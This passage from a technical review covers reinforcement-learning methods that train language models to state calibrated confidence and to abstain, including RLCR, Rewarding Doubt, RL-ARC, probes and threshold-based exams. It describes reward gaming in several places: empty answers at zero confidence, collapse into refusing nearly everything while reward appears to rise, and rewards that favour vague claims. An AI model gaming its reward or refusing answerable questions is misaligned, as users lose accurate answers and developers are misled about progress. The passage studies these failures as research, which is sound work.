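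Discrimination transferred better than calibration. The AUROC was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets, slightly higher than on HotpotQA itself, while the correctness-trained model had an AUROC of 0.50 on all six. A developer with some labelled examples from a new subject could therefore rescale the confidences to correct their level without changing their order.

CommonsenseQA is the only dataset on which the correctness-trained model looks better calibrated. Damani and colleagues explain that this model states a confidence between 85% and 100% on nearly every question in every dataset. It happens to answer 90.8% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so its ECE there is 0.09, compared with 0.88 on SimpleQA, where its stated confidence is just as high.

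The same coincidence affects the Brier score. On CommonsenseQA alone, the average squared gap is 0.09 for the correctness-trained model and 0.17 for RLCR, because a constant report near the true accuracy scores well under any proper rule. Averaged over CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA, the gap is about 0.49 for the correctness-trained model and 0.21 for RLCR. An evaluation therefore needs datasets of varied difficulty.

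Low confidence can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, with a squared-error loss, to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Its ECE was an excellent 0.06 on SimpleQA, but 0.42 on CommonsenseQA and 0.63 on GSM8K. The last two results are possible only if the classifier gave low probabilities to answers that were mostly right.

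### Training the confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the confidence, whereas RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together. The model first answers the question, and that answer stays fixed while PPO adjusts the confidence tokens, which give a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, with confidences clipped slightly away from 0 and 1.

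For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A common alternative, which measures how often the model repeats an answer over several attempts, gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821 and took much more computation per question. The gains in calibration varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B reached an ECE of 0.026, compared with 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. All four had an AUROC above 0.86, so the Qwen models' confidence scores ranked their answers well even though the overall level of confidence was still off.

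These AUROCs are much higher than RLCR's, but the dataset probably accounts for part of the difference. TriviaQA questions test isolated facts, which a model has usually either learned or not. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.18 on TriviaQA for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence before any calibration training.

The gains again transferred unevenly to other datasets. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the TriviaQA-trained Llama-3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and found that training had lowered the ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 and raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but the ECE did not improve (0.282 before training and 0.293 after). Training a model on QAMPARI, whose questions each have several right answers, reduced its ECE on that dataset from 0.532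 to 0.082, but its AUROC reached only 0.69.

SaySelf (Tianyang Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to use the Brier score as a reward. Damani and colleagues say it optimises only calibration and was tested only on tasks without long reasoning. They adapted the idea by training their correctness-trained Qwen2.5-7B further on HotpotQA, with the Brier score as the only reward. When the reward applied to the whole response, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and accuracy fell to zero. When it applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

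That result is hard to reconcile with the strong discrimination in *Rewarding Doubt*, which also trains only the confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that their correctness-trained model was a poor starting point because its outputs may have become too uniform. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models and also used a different kind of question.

### Scoring confidence in the reasoning

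*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model also report its confidence that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, the model loses 0.4 times the squared difference between its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, it loses 0.15 times the square of its confidence in the reasoning. This is meant to discourage the model from being confident in an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it.

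Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reran RLCR for comparison. On the mathematics tests, the average ECE was 0.40 with a correctness reward, 0.22 with RLCR and 0.18 with RL-ARC. On six datasets from other fields, it was 0.50, 0.20 and 0.16, respectively. RL-ARC also lost less accuracy than RLCR. On the mathematics tests, accuracy was 56.9% with the correctness reward, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC.

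The advantage over RLCR is less certain than these averages suggest. The mathematics average gives much weight to three competition sets of only 30 to 40 problems each, and ten-bin ECE is very noisy on sets that small. On 1,000 held-out problems from the same source as the training data, RLCR had the lower ECE (0.03 versus 0.06).

Discrimination hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B. RL-ARC and RLCR both had an AUROC of 0.54 outside mathematics. As a control, Lee and Lee also shuffled RL-ARC's confidences at random among the answers, which destroys any link between an answer and its confidence but keeps the overall distribution. Shuffling made calibration worse, as they emphasise, but outside mathematics the ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, far below the 0.50 of the correctness-trained model. Nearly all of the improvement over that model therefore came from a better overall distribution of confidences.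 The results for Qwen3-8B are more favourable, with an AUROC on mathematics of 0.83 for RL-ARC and 0.76 for RLCR.

The two added penalties also make the reward slightly improper. For an answer with a success probability of 0.7, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 0.67 for the answer and 0.58 for the reasoning. This distortion is too small to matter much in practice, and it doesn't explain the gain. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, the model again maximized its expected reward by stating its true confidence in the answer, and the ECE outside mathematics was 0.15.

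Their reruns are also an independent check on RLCR. It improved calibration on all three models they tried, and on HotpotQA it reduced the ECE from 0.43 to 0.07. But it sometimes noticeably lowered accuracy. A Llama-8B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs got 59.5% of the mathematics problems right with a correctness reward and only 52.1% with RLCR.

### Whether the reward is responsible

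The correctness-trained model in these comparisons never practised stating a confidence, so almost any relevant training might have improved its calibration. Prompting alone made little difference, as ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 when Damani and colleagues asked their correctness-trained model for the same written analysis of uncertainty that RLCR produces. The RLCR model's ECE was still 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

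A harder test is comparison with a separate estimator, which learns from the same record of right and wrong answers used for the reward but leaves the answering model unchanged. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second 7B model as the estimator, Lee and Lee trained an external estimator, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on the answering model's internal activations. The table compares each estimator with a reward-trained model, which is RLCR in the first six rows and *Rewarding Doubt* in the last three. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

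| Study and training data | Test data | Trained with the reward | Separate estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.07, 0.66 |
| | Other subjects | 0.21, 0.68 | 0.24, 0.58 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.10, 0.78 |
| | Other subjects | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.33, 0.55 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics (Qwen3-8B) | Mathematics | 0.16, 0.76 | 0.20, 0.83 |
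| | Other subjects | 0.22, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.57 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.02, 0.86 | 0.02, 0.82 |
| | MedQA | 0.11, 0.66 | 0.21, 0.55 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.29, 0.64 | 0.48, 0.54 |

On familiar questions, the estimators do about as well as the reward-trained model, and they separate right from wrong answers better on mathematics. Good calibration on familiar questions seems to come from the correctness labels, whichever method uses them. The reward-trained model has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, where it is ahead on both measures in every row of the table, though some of the margins are small. The squared-error classifier, which the table omits, came within 0.02 of RLCR's ECE when both had trained on mathematics.

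Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the better transfer: the model reasons explicitly about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence. They have some evidence on the first. Without the written analysis, RLCR's ECE outside HotpotQA rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters also predicted correctness better from RLCR's responses than from those of the correctness-trained model, but a classifier with 7 billion did equally well with both. The analysis thus seems to make explicit signs of error that a larger classifier can detect from the solution alone.

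Token probabilities are an alternative that needs no training. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had the highest AUROC of any method, 0.72, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. On mathematics its AUROC was only 0.52, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, as in the experiments of Yaldiz and colleagues.

### What the activations contain

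A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, fitted to predict whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA, but they placed it at the final layer. Xi and colleagues found that probes work best about 60 to 65% of the way through the layers. A probe at that depth, reading Qwen3-14B's activations just before it wrote its answer, had an ECE of 0.015 on TriviaQA. On three other sets of factual questions, without further fitting, the probe's ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078, while the model's stated confidence was off by 0.44 to 0.66. Damani and colleagues' results therefore probably understate what a probe can do.

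A probe can also find information that a model does not express even after calibration training. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained Qwen3-8B with the DCPO recipe and tested it on competition mathematics. A probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for token probabilities, the best alternative. The gap was wider before the training, when the figures were 0.89 and 0.75. The probe was no better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.14 compared with 0.13 for the trained model's stated confidence after rescaling.

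Xi and colleagues then collected Qwen3-14B's responses to TriviaQA questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. Without reinforcement learning, this lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average over the three other datasets. *ConfTuner*, which applies the Brier score as a supervised loss, reached 0.048 and 0.125 on the same model, and its AUROC on the other datasets was higher (0.82 compared with 0.78). Rescaling the original confidences to fit TriviaQA gave an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but 0.274 on the other datasets.

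A model can learn to state calibrated confidence on short factual questions without a reward. Mathematics may be harder for this approach, because the probe's ranking carried over to MATH-500 but its numerical scale did not.

The probe results also suggest a limit for every method that relies on a model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Xi and colleagues' probe was good at recognising which questions Qwen3-14B could answer, but it separated right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only 0.65. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's confidence still averaged 0.67.

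### Larger models

Damani and colleagues, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and Lee and Lee trained models with three to nine billion parameters. Xi and colleagues trained a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, but used supervised fine-tuning. None of these groups applied a scoring-rule reward to a frontier model, so their results don't show how well the method would work on one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect it to work similarly well on larger models but lacked the computing power to check. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiments, Qwen3-8B was by far the most accurate of the three models before training, and its calibration improved the least.

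## Abstention, and confidence as many abstention decisions at once

The simplest way to use a stated confidence is to withhold answers that are too likely to be wrong. A developer can also train this decision directly, by letting the model say "I don't know" and penalizing errors. The two approaches are closely related because a proper joint reward is an average of many abstention tests, each with its own level of caution.

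### A price for wrong answers

Suppose an exam pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. If the model's best answer has a success probability of p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This expected score is positive exactly when p is above t. With p = 0.7, for example, answering scores 0.4 on average at t = 0.5 and −0.2 at t = 0.75. An exam that gives t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive, since subtracting t from each of its scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the first version. At t = 0 there is no penalty for errors, and the exam measures plain accuracy.

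### Why accuracy grading favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this exam in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an influential argument about why models state falsehoods with confidence. Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them if it has barely seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

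Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They prove that, as with a correctness reward, the best guess always has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer containing errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the incentive affects the model even if nobody uses the benchmark as a reward.

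They propose adding the penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in the question. Their *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls this an open rubric and tests it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Of two OpenAI models tested without a stated rubric, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%.

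The main experiment tested whether a developer would want a simple remedy for false answers. The model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Without a stated rubric, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four models (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%), which would deter a developer who competes on accuracy. When the prompt included a rubric stating the penalty for false answers, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. But stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

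One objection to this programme is that abstaining also loses right answers, and the drop in Gemini's accuracy is a loss of this kind. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, and gives 0.70 to 0.85 as the usual AUROC on realistic factual questions. Of the two calibrated models discussed earlier, both with an overall accuracy of 60%, the one that always states 0.6 must abstain on everything at t = 0.75 and scores 0. The one that states 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones answers the easy half and averages 0.3 over the whole exam. A better grading scheme rewards the ability to discriminate but can't give it to a model that lacks it.

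*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstention helps but argues that calibration does not correct errors caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. A penalty can teach a model to lower its confidence on questions of a type it often gets wrong, but the model still won't know the answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but do not separate them experimentally. Their proof shows that the incentive exists, but not how many of today's false answers it explains.

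The *Nature* paper also acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test without a stated rubric is closer to ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses such a test on products that look up documents before answering. It grades them with a penalty of 4, which implies a threshold of 0.8, but leaves both unstated to measure how the products behave as sold.

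### Averaging over all thresholds

An exam with a single threshold reveals only whether the model puts p above or below t. To learn more, a developer can ask for a confidence q and enter it in many exams at once. In each exam the answer counts if q is at least t, and otherwise the model abstains. Let ρ(t) be the weight on the exam with threshold t. The model then receives f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where

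f(q) = ∫₀^q ρ(t) dt

g(q) = −∫₀^q ρ(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Its expected reward is the sum of what it expects from each exam that it enters:

p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q) = ∫₀^q ρ(t) (p − t)/(1 − t) dt.

The integrand is positive for thresholds below p and negative for those above it. Raising q towards p therefore adds exams that increase the expected reward, while raising it past p adds exams that reduce it. The honest report q = p maximizes the expected reward, and it is the only report that does so if every threshold has some weight. An honest model's expected reward also never falls as p rises, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

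The simplest choice is equal weight on every threshold, ρ(t) = 1. The integrals give

f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q).

The logarithm comes from the strictest exams, whose penalties grow without limit as t approaches 1. The weight ρ(t) = 2(1 − t) shrinks each exam in proportion to 1 − t, so no penalty exceeds 2, and the integrals become

f(q) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q².

This is exactly the RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty. The two rewards differ most for confident errors:

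| Stated confidence | Equal weight, right | Equal weight, wrong | RLCR, right | RLCR, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 | 1.00 | −0.98 |

The curvature weight is w(q) = ρ(q)/(1 − q), which is 1/(1 − q) for the equal-weight reward and 2 for RLCR. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected equal-weight reward by about 0.13, and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either misstatement lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with both rewards. On one set of mathematics problems, both models were well calibrated and about equally accurate. On another, DeepMath-103K, the equal-weight model solved only 33% of the easy problems, while the RLCR model solved 51%. The equal-weight reward gives no incentive to answer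 wrongly, so the model's lower accuracy probably comes from the optimisation, where unbounded penalties can produce very large updates.

Tan and colleagues also proved the converse, for any smooth joint reward that meets three conditions: honesty is a best policy, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, and an honest model never loses reward by having a better answer. Every such reward is a weighted average of abstention exams plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with the constant for right answers at least as large as the other.

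The main step is that, under a proper rule, raising q slightly makes a wrong answer lose q/(1 − q) units for every unit a right answer gains. This ratio is the penalty in the exam with threshold q, and f′(q) is the weight on that exam. The plain correctness reward puts no weight on any exam and consists only of the constant 1 for a right answer. The log score fails the condition on the constants because, at very low confidence, it gives a right answer a lower score than a wrong one.

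A developer can choose the weights to suit the decisions that users will face, as with the single-threshold rules of Buja and colleagues. After training, each user can apply a different threshold to the same stated confidence.

### Training on one threshold at a time

If a joint reward is an average of exams, a developer could instead draw one exam at random for each question and state its threshold in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried both approaches on Qwen3-4B with mathematics problems in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Kalai and colleagues use "behavioural calibration" to mean that a model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise.

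Stating a random threshold in the prompt did not work. The model refused about equally often at every threshold, and refused too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. After the division, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the rewards are only centred on the group mean, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 when the penalty is 1 and −4.5 when it is 9. The threshold affects the divided advantages only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and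 abstentions. In the paper's experiments, such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

Their method, RLEC, drops the division. It also multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b, which limits the largest penalties without changing the decision rule, and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Restoring the division made the model insensitive to the target again, which is good evidence for their diagnosis.

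Another of their tests shows that a model may not learn the behavior its reward favors. With b fixed at 1, the exam's possible scores are 1 − t, 0 and −t, and its average score over all thresholds is half the RLCR reward. The model nevertheless failed to distinguish the targets. At the start of training, it apparently needs the larger penalties to learn when to abstain.

RLEC still falls short on obscure facts. The 4B model can correctly answer only about 5% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified. After RLEC training, its accuracy on the questions it answered missed the target accuracy by an average of 0.38 across ten targets, compared with 0.39 for a model trained only for correctness. The RLEC model abstained more often but was little better at choosing which questions to answer.

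He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR by discarding RLCR's answers whenever the stated confidence was below the target. They scored both with the exam that awards 1 − t, 0 or −t. Over all questions, RLCR had the higher average score at four billion parameters (0.235 versus 0.214) and RLEC at 30 billion (0.261 versus 0.236). RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy at both sizes and allowed finer control, because RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. Neither method is clearly better overall, but an advantage of RLCR is that readers can see its stated confidence and choose a threshold afterwards.

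### Training on the average

Wu and colleagues had more success when they averaged the exams over thresholds and trained the model to state a confidence. Their bounded exam gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining at threshold t, and −1 for a wrong answer. Weighting the thresholds equally gives the RLCR reward again. A second version put most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a truncated log score plus a reward for correctness. A third approach used the final prediction of the critic, PPO's reward-predicting network, as the confidence, so the model did not have to state one.

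The models were tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error here is a smoothed variant of the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Equal weight on the bounded exams | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
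| Weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.174 |
| PPO critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 |

The averaged rewards greatly improved both calibration and discrimination without lowering accuracy. An AUROC of 0.90 is far above what Damani and colleagues obtained on mathematics. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because GPT-5 had no training on this task. In addition, a model that fails on most problems has more obvious failures to recognise. Differences of a few points in accuracy mean little on 100 problems. On the easier AIME 2024 competition, the equal-weight model had a calibration error of 0.032 and an AUROC of 0.955.

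As the theory predicts, abstention improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more when the weight was on extreme thresholds than when the weights were equal, although the confidences ranked the answers less well.

The critic was the best calibrated on BeyondAIME but transferred poorly. On SimpleQA, which is far from the training data, its calibration error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the equal-weight model and 0.821 before training. Even the equal-weight model was still much too confident on SimpleQA, where it answered only 5.8% of questions correctly.

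Wu and colleagues also trained the model to attach a confidence to each step of its solution, so that a user interface can highlight doubtful steps while leaving the solution readable. They had labels only for final answers, so they scored the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. When another model judged the individual steps, the AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.788. Using the lowest confidence worked better for individual steps than multiplying the confidences. A product can look reasonable for the whole solution even when every factor is too high. For example, ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11.

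### Three-level rewards with a fixed penalty

Many developers use a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, with L fixed throughout training. Under this reward, the model should answer when its probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). In TruthRL, one of two examples He and colleagues describe, L is 1, so the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. The other, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each of several penalties, and its developers argued that one model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. The results of RLEC count against that argument, at least for the range of targets He and colleagues tested.

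A fixed penalty suits a product in which every error does the same known amount of harm. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that it can also teach a model to refuse nearly everything. With a penalty of 4, a model that answers every question with 60% accuracy earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 on average, while refusing everything earns 0. The quickest way to improve is to answer all questions less often, even those the model nearly always gets right, because the same parameters control the decision for all of them.

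The model should then learn to resume answering the easy questions, but the training signal has faded. Let σ(v) be the probability of answering, where σ is the logistic function and v a number that the model computes. The gradient with respect to v is

σ′(v) [p − (1 − p)L − β(v − v₀)].

The first two terms in the bracket are the expected reward for answering. The last comes from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength β and starting value v₀. The factor σ′(v) multiplies all three terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the effects of the reward and the penalty shrink together. Refusals also don't show which answers would have been right, so the model has little chance to improve its answers. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1 towards 0, which makes the training curve look like progress.

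GRPO also distorts the abstention threshold when answers are so rare that a group of eight contains at most one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty, so the effective threshold becomes 0.5. With L = 4.5, the model should abstain when p is below 0.82, but these updates encourage it to answer whenever p is above 0.5.

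In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, the three-level reward led the model to abstain on questions it could still solve. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model eventually began to answer again. Their theory doesn't strictly cover ordinary language models, whose answers and refusals share all their parameters, so much of the evidence for such models comes from these experiments.

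Their remedy is to make the model always answer and state a confidence, reward it with a strictly proper score plus correctness, and apply the threshold only at deployment. The gradient on the confidence is then w(q)(p − q), which does not shrink merely because the confidence is low. This assumes the model outputs its confidence directly as a number. A model that writes its confidence in words still has to sample a given level before reinforcement learning can reward that level. Even then, every response contains an answer to grade, so the model keeps learning about correctness.

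### Questions without an answer

All of these rewards assume that each question has an answer the grader can recognise, but some questions have none. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes questions about invented things, events after the model's training data ends, and context that the questioner has withheld. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then reply "not enough information" with a confidence of 1, or guess with a confidence near 0 and point out what is missing. Either reply is honest under a proper score, and which one training favours depends on what the grader counts as correct.

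In the modified HotpotQA set, a third of the questions lack both relevant paragraphs, but only the original answer counts as correct. "Not enough information" is therefore graded as wrong, and the best policy is to guess with low confidence. However, RLCR gives very little incentive to guess. A model that reports its true probability p of being right earns p² on average, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025, compared with 0.05 under a plain correctness reward. A refusal earns nothing under either reward, provided its stated confidence under RLCR is 0.

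A low-confidence guess is calibrated, but it still gives the reader an answer that is probably false. The *Nature* paper argues that it is often better to withhold such an answer, particularly from readers who ignore confidence warnings.

The alternative is to label the unanswerable questions and count "not enough information" as the right answer to them. Suppose a question has a 30% chance of being unanswerable, and the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right if it is answerable. Guessing then succeeds 14% of the time and refusing 30%, so the model should refuse and state a confidence of 0.3. That is the probability that the question has no answer, which differs from the probability that the model doesn't know the answer. If a third of the training questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing has a one-in-three chance of being right on any question, and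 the model will refuse whenever a guess would do worse. Some of those refusals will tell users that a question can't be answered when the model just doesn't know the answer.

The distinction matters when a question is about a real but obscure publication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compares such questions with unanswerable ones because the model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest replies differ. When the publication is real but obscure, "I don't know" is honest and "there is no such publication" is false.

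A developer can give "I don't know" a fixed reward without using labels. Under RLCR, a reward of 0.25 makes abstaining the better choice whenever p² is below 0.25, or p is below 0.5. The fixed reward treats unanswerable questions the same as questions whose answers the model doesn't know. It also reintroduces abstention as a separate action, with the risk of collapse that Che and colleagues describe. To teach a model to tell users that a question has no answer, the developer still needs examples labelled as unanswerable.

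## Hedging in numbers, claims and words

A model that is unsure of an answer can hedge against being wrong in three ways. It can move its stated confidence towards the middle of the scale, make a vaguer claim, or spread its probability over several answers. Scoring rules treat these differently. A proper rule penalises a stated confidence that differs from what the model believes, most joint rewards favour a vaguer claim, and spreading probability doesn't raise the reward unless the reward covers more than one answer.

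### Shading the number

Under a strictly proper rule, any report other than the true probability lowers the expected score. A cautious person might still report a less extreme probability to avoid a very bad score. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so if a trained model's confidences cluster near the middle, risk aversion is not the cause.

The model's record shows whether it is shading its confidences. If it is, more than 70% of the answers it marks 0.7 are right, and fewer than 30% of those it marks 0.3. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones does best to report its overall accuracy for all of them. Its confidences may then look shaded, but stretching them towards 0 and 1 would make them worse.

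Noisy grading can cause real shading. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, it accepts an answer with a 0.95 probability of being correct about 86% of the time, and one with a 0.05 probability about 14% of the time. A proper rule trains the model to predict the verdict, so the best reports are 0.86 and 0.14. An evaluation that used the same grader would not reveal this shading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, distinguishes random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. Training with a grader that makes the same mistakes as the model would raise the model's confidence in those mistakes.

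The log score can cause shading when the model doesn't control its number exactly. Suppose an answer has a success probability of 0.95, and the model's number is equally likely to land 0.04 above or below its target. Under the Brier score, the best target is 0.95, because the scatter lowers the expected score by the same amount whatever the target. Under the log score, the best target is about 0.93, because a miss towards 1 lowers the expected score more than an equal miss towards the middle.

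Small samples also justify honest caution. If a model has answered all 20 questions of some type correctly and had no prior view of its ability, its best estimate of the probability that it will answer the next one correctly is 21/22, or about 0.955, under any proper rule. Reporting 0.999 lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.002 but the expected log score by 0.13. Training with the log score therefore discourages extreme reports much more strongly than training with the Brier score.

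The best evidence of shading comes from forecasting systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news, makes ten forecasts per question and averages them. The averages clustered away from 0 and 1. Multiplying their log-odds by √3, which moves 0.7 to about 0.81, reduced the average squared error from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on a benchmark of 498 questions. Changing the prompt mostly did not help.

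However, averaging itself pulls forecasts towards the middle. If each run finds different evidence, the combined evidence often justifies a more extreme forecast than the average of the runs. The median forecasts of expert human forecasters needed almost the same correction (a factor of 1.72), so the clustering may have little to do with language models in particular.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found a similar pattern without this averaging. Models that saw prediction-market prices usually gave more conservative probabilities than the market to outcomes that later happened, even when the market was nearly certain. But a model in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics.

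Experiments with scoring-rule rewards more often show confidence stuck at high values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before such training, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. RLCR training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In *EmoCaliber* (2025), which trained a model to recognise emotions in images, a Brier reward with standard GRPO concentrated confidence above 0.9. Switching to a log-based reward and no longer dividing by the standard deviation corrected this, but the two changes were made together, so their separate effects are unclear.

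A low number isn't always a hedge either. In one run by Tan and colleagues, a small model's average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. They concluded that the model had probably mistaken a scale of 0 to 100 for one of 0 to 10, so that its "10" meant certainty. When they repeated the run, the problem did not recur.

### Making the claim vaguer

Suppose a user asks when an event happened, and the model gives "1943" a 40% chance of being right and "the 1940s" a 90% chance. If the grader accepts either form, a correctness reward averages 0.4 for the year and 0.9 for the decade. Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports its confidence p receives p² on average, which is 0.16 for the year and 0.81 for the decade. The average reward for the decade is therefore a little over twice that for the year under the correctness reward, and about five times under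 RLCR.

This preference follows from the same property that rules out deliberately wrong answers. Damani and colleagues proved that, among calibrated answers, RLCR gives the highest reward to the one most likely to be correct, however uninformative it is. "The twentieth century" would get an even higher reward than "the 1940s".

A strict grader removes the incentive to answer vaguely. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact string match, so "the 1940s" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "1943". Unit tests for code and checks of numerical answers are also strict. The risk of rewarding vague answers is greater when a language model judges correctness, unless its instructions specify how precise the answer must be. The risk is greatest in long text, where a fact-checker usually accepts any true statement, however uninformative.

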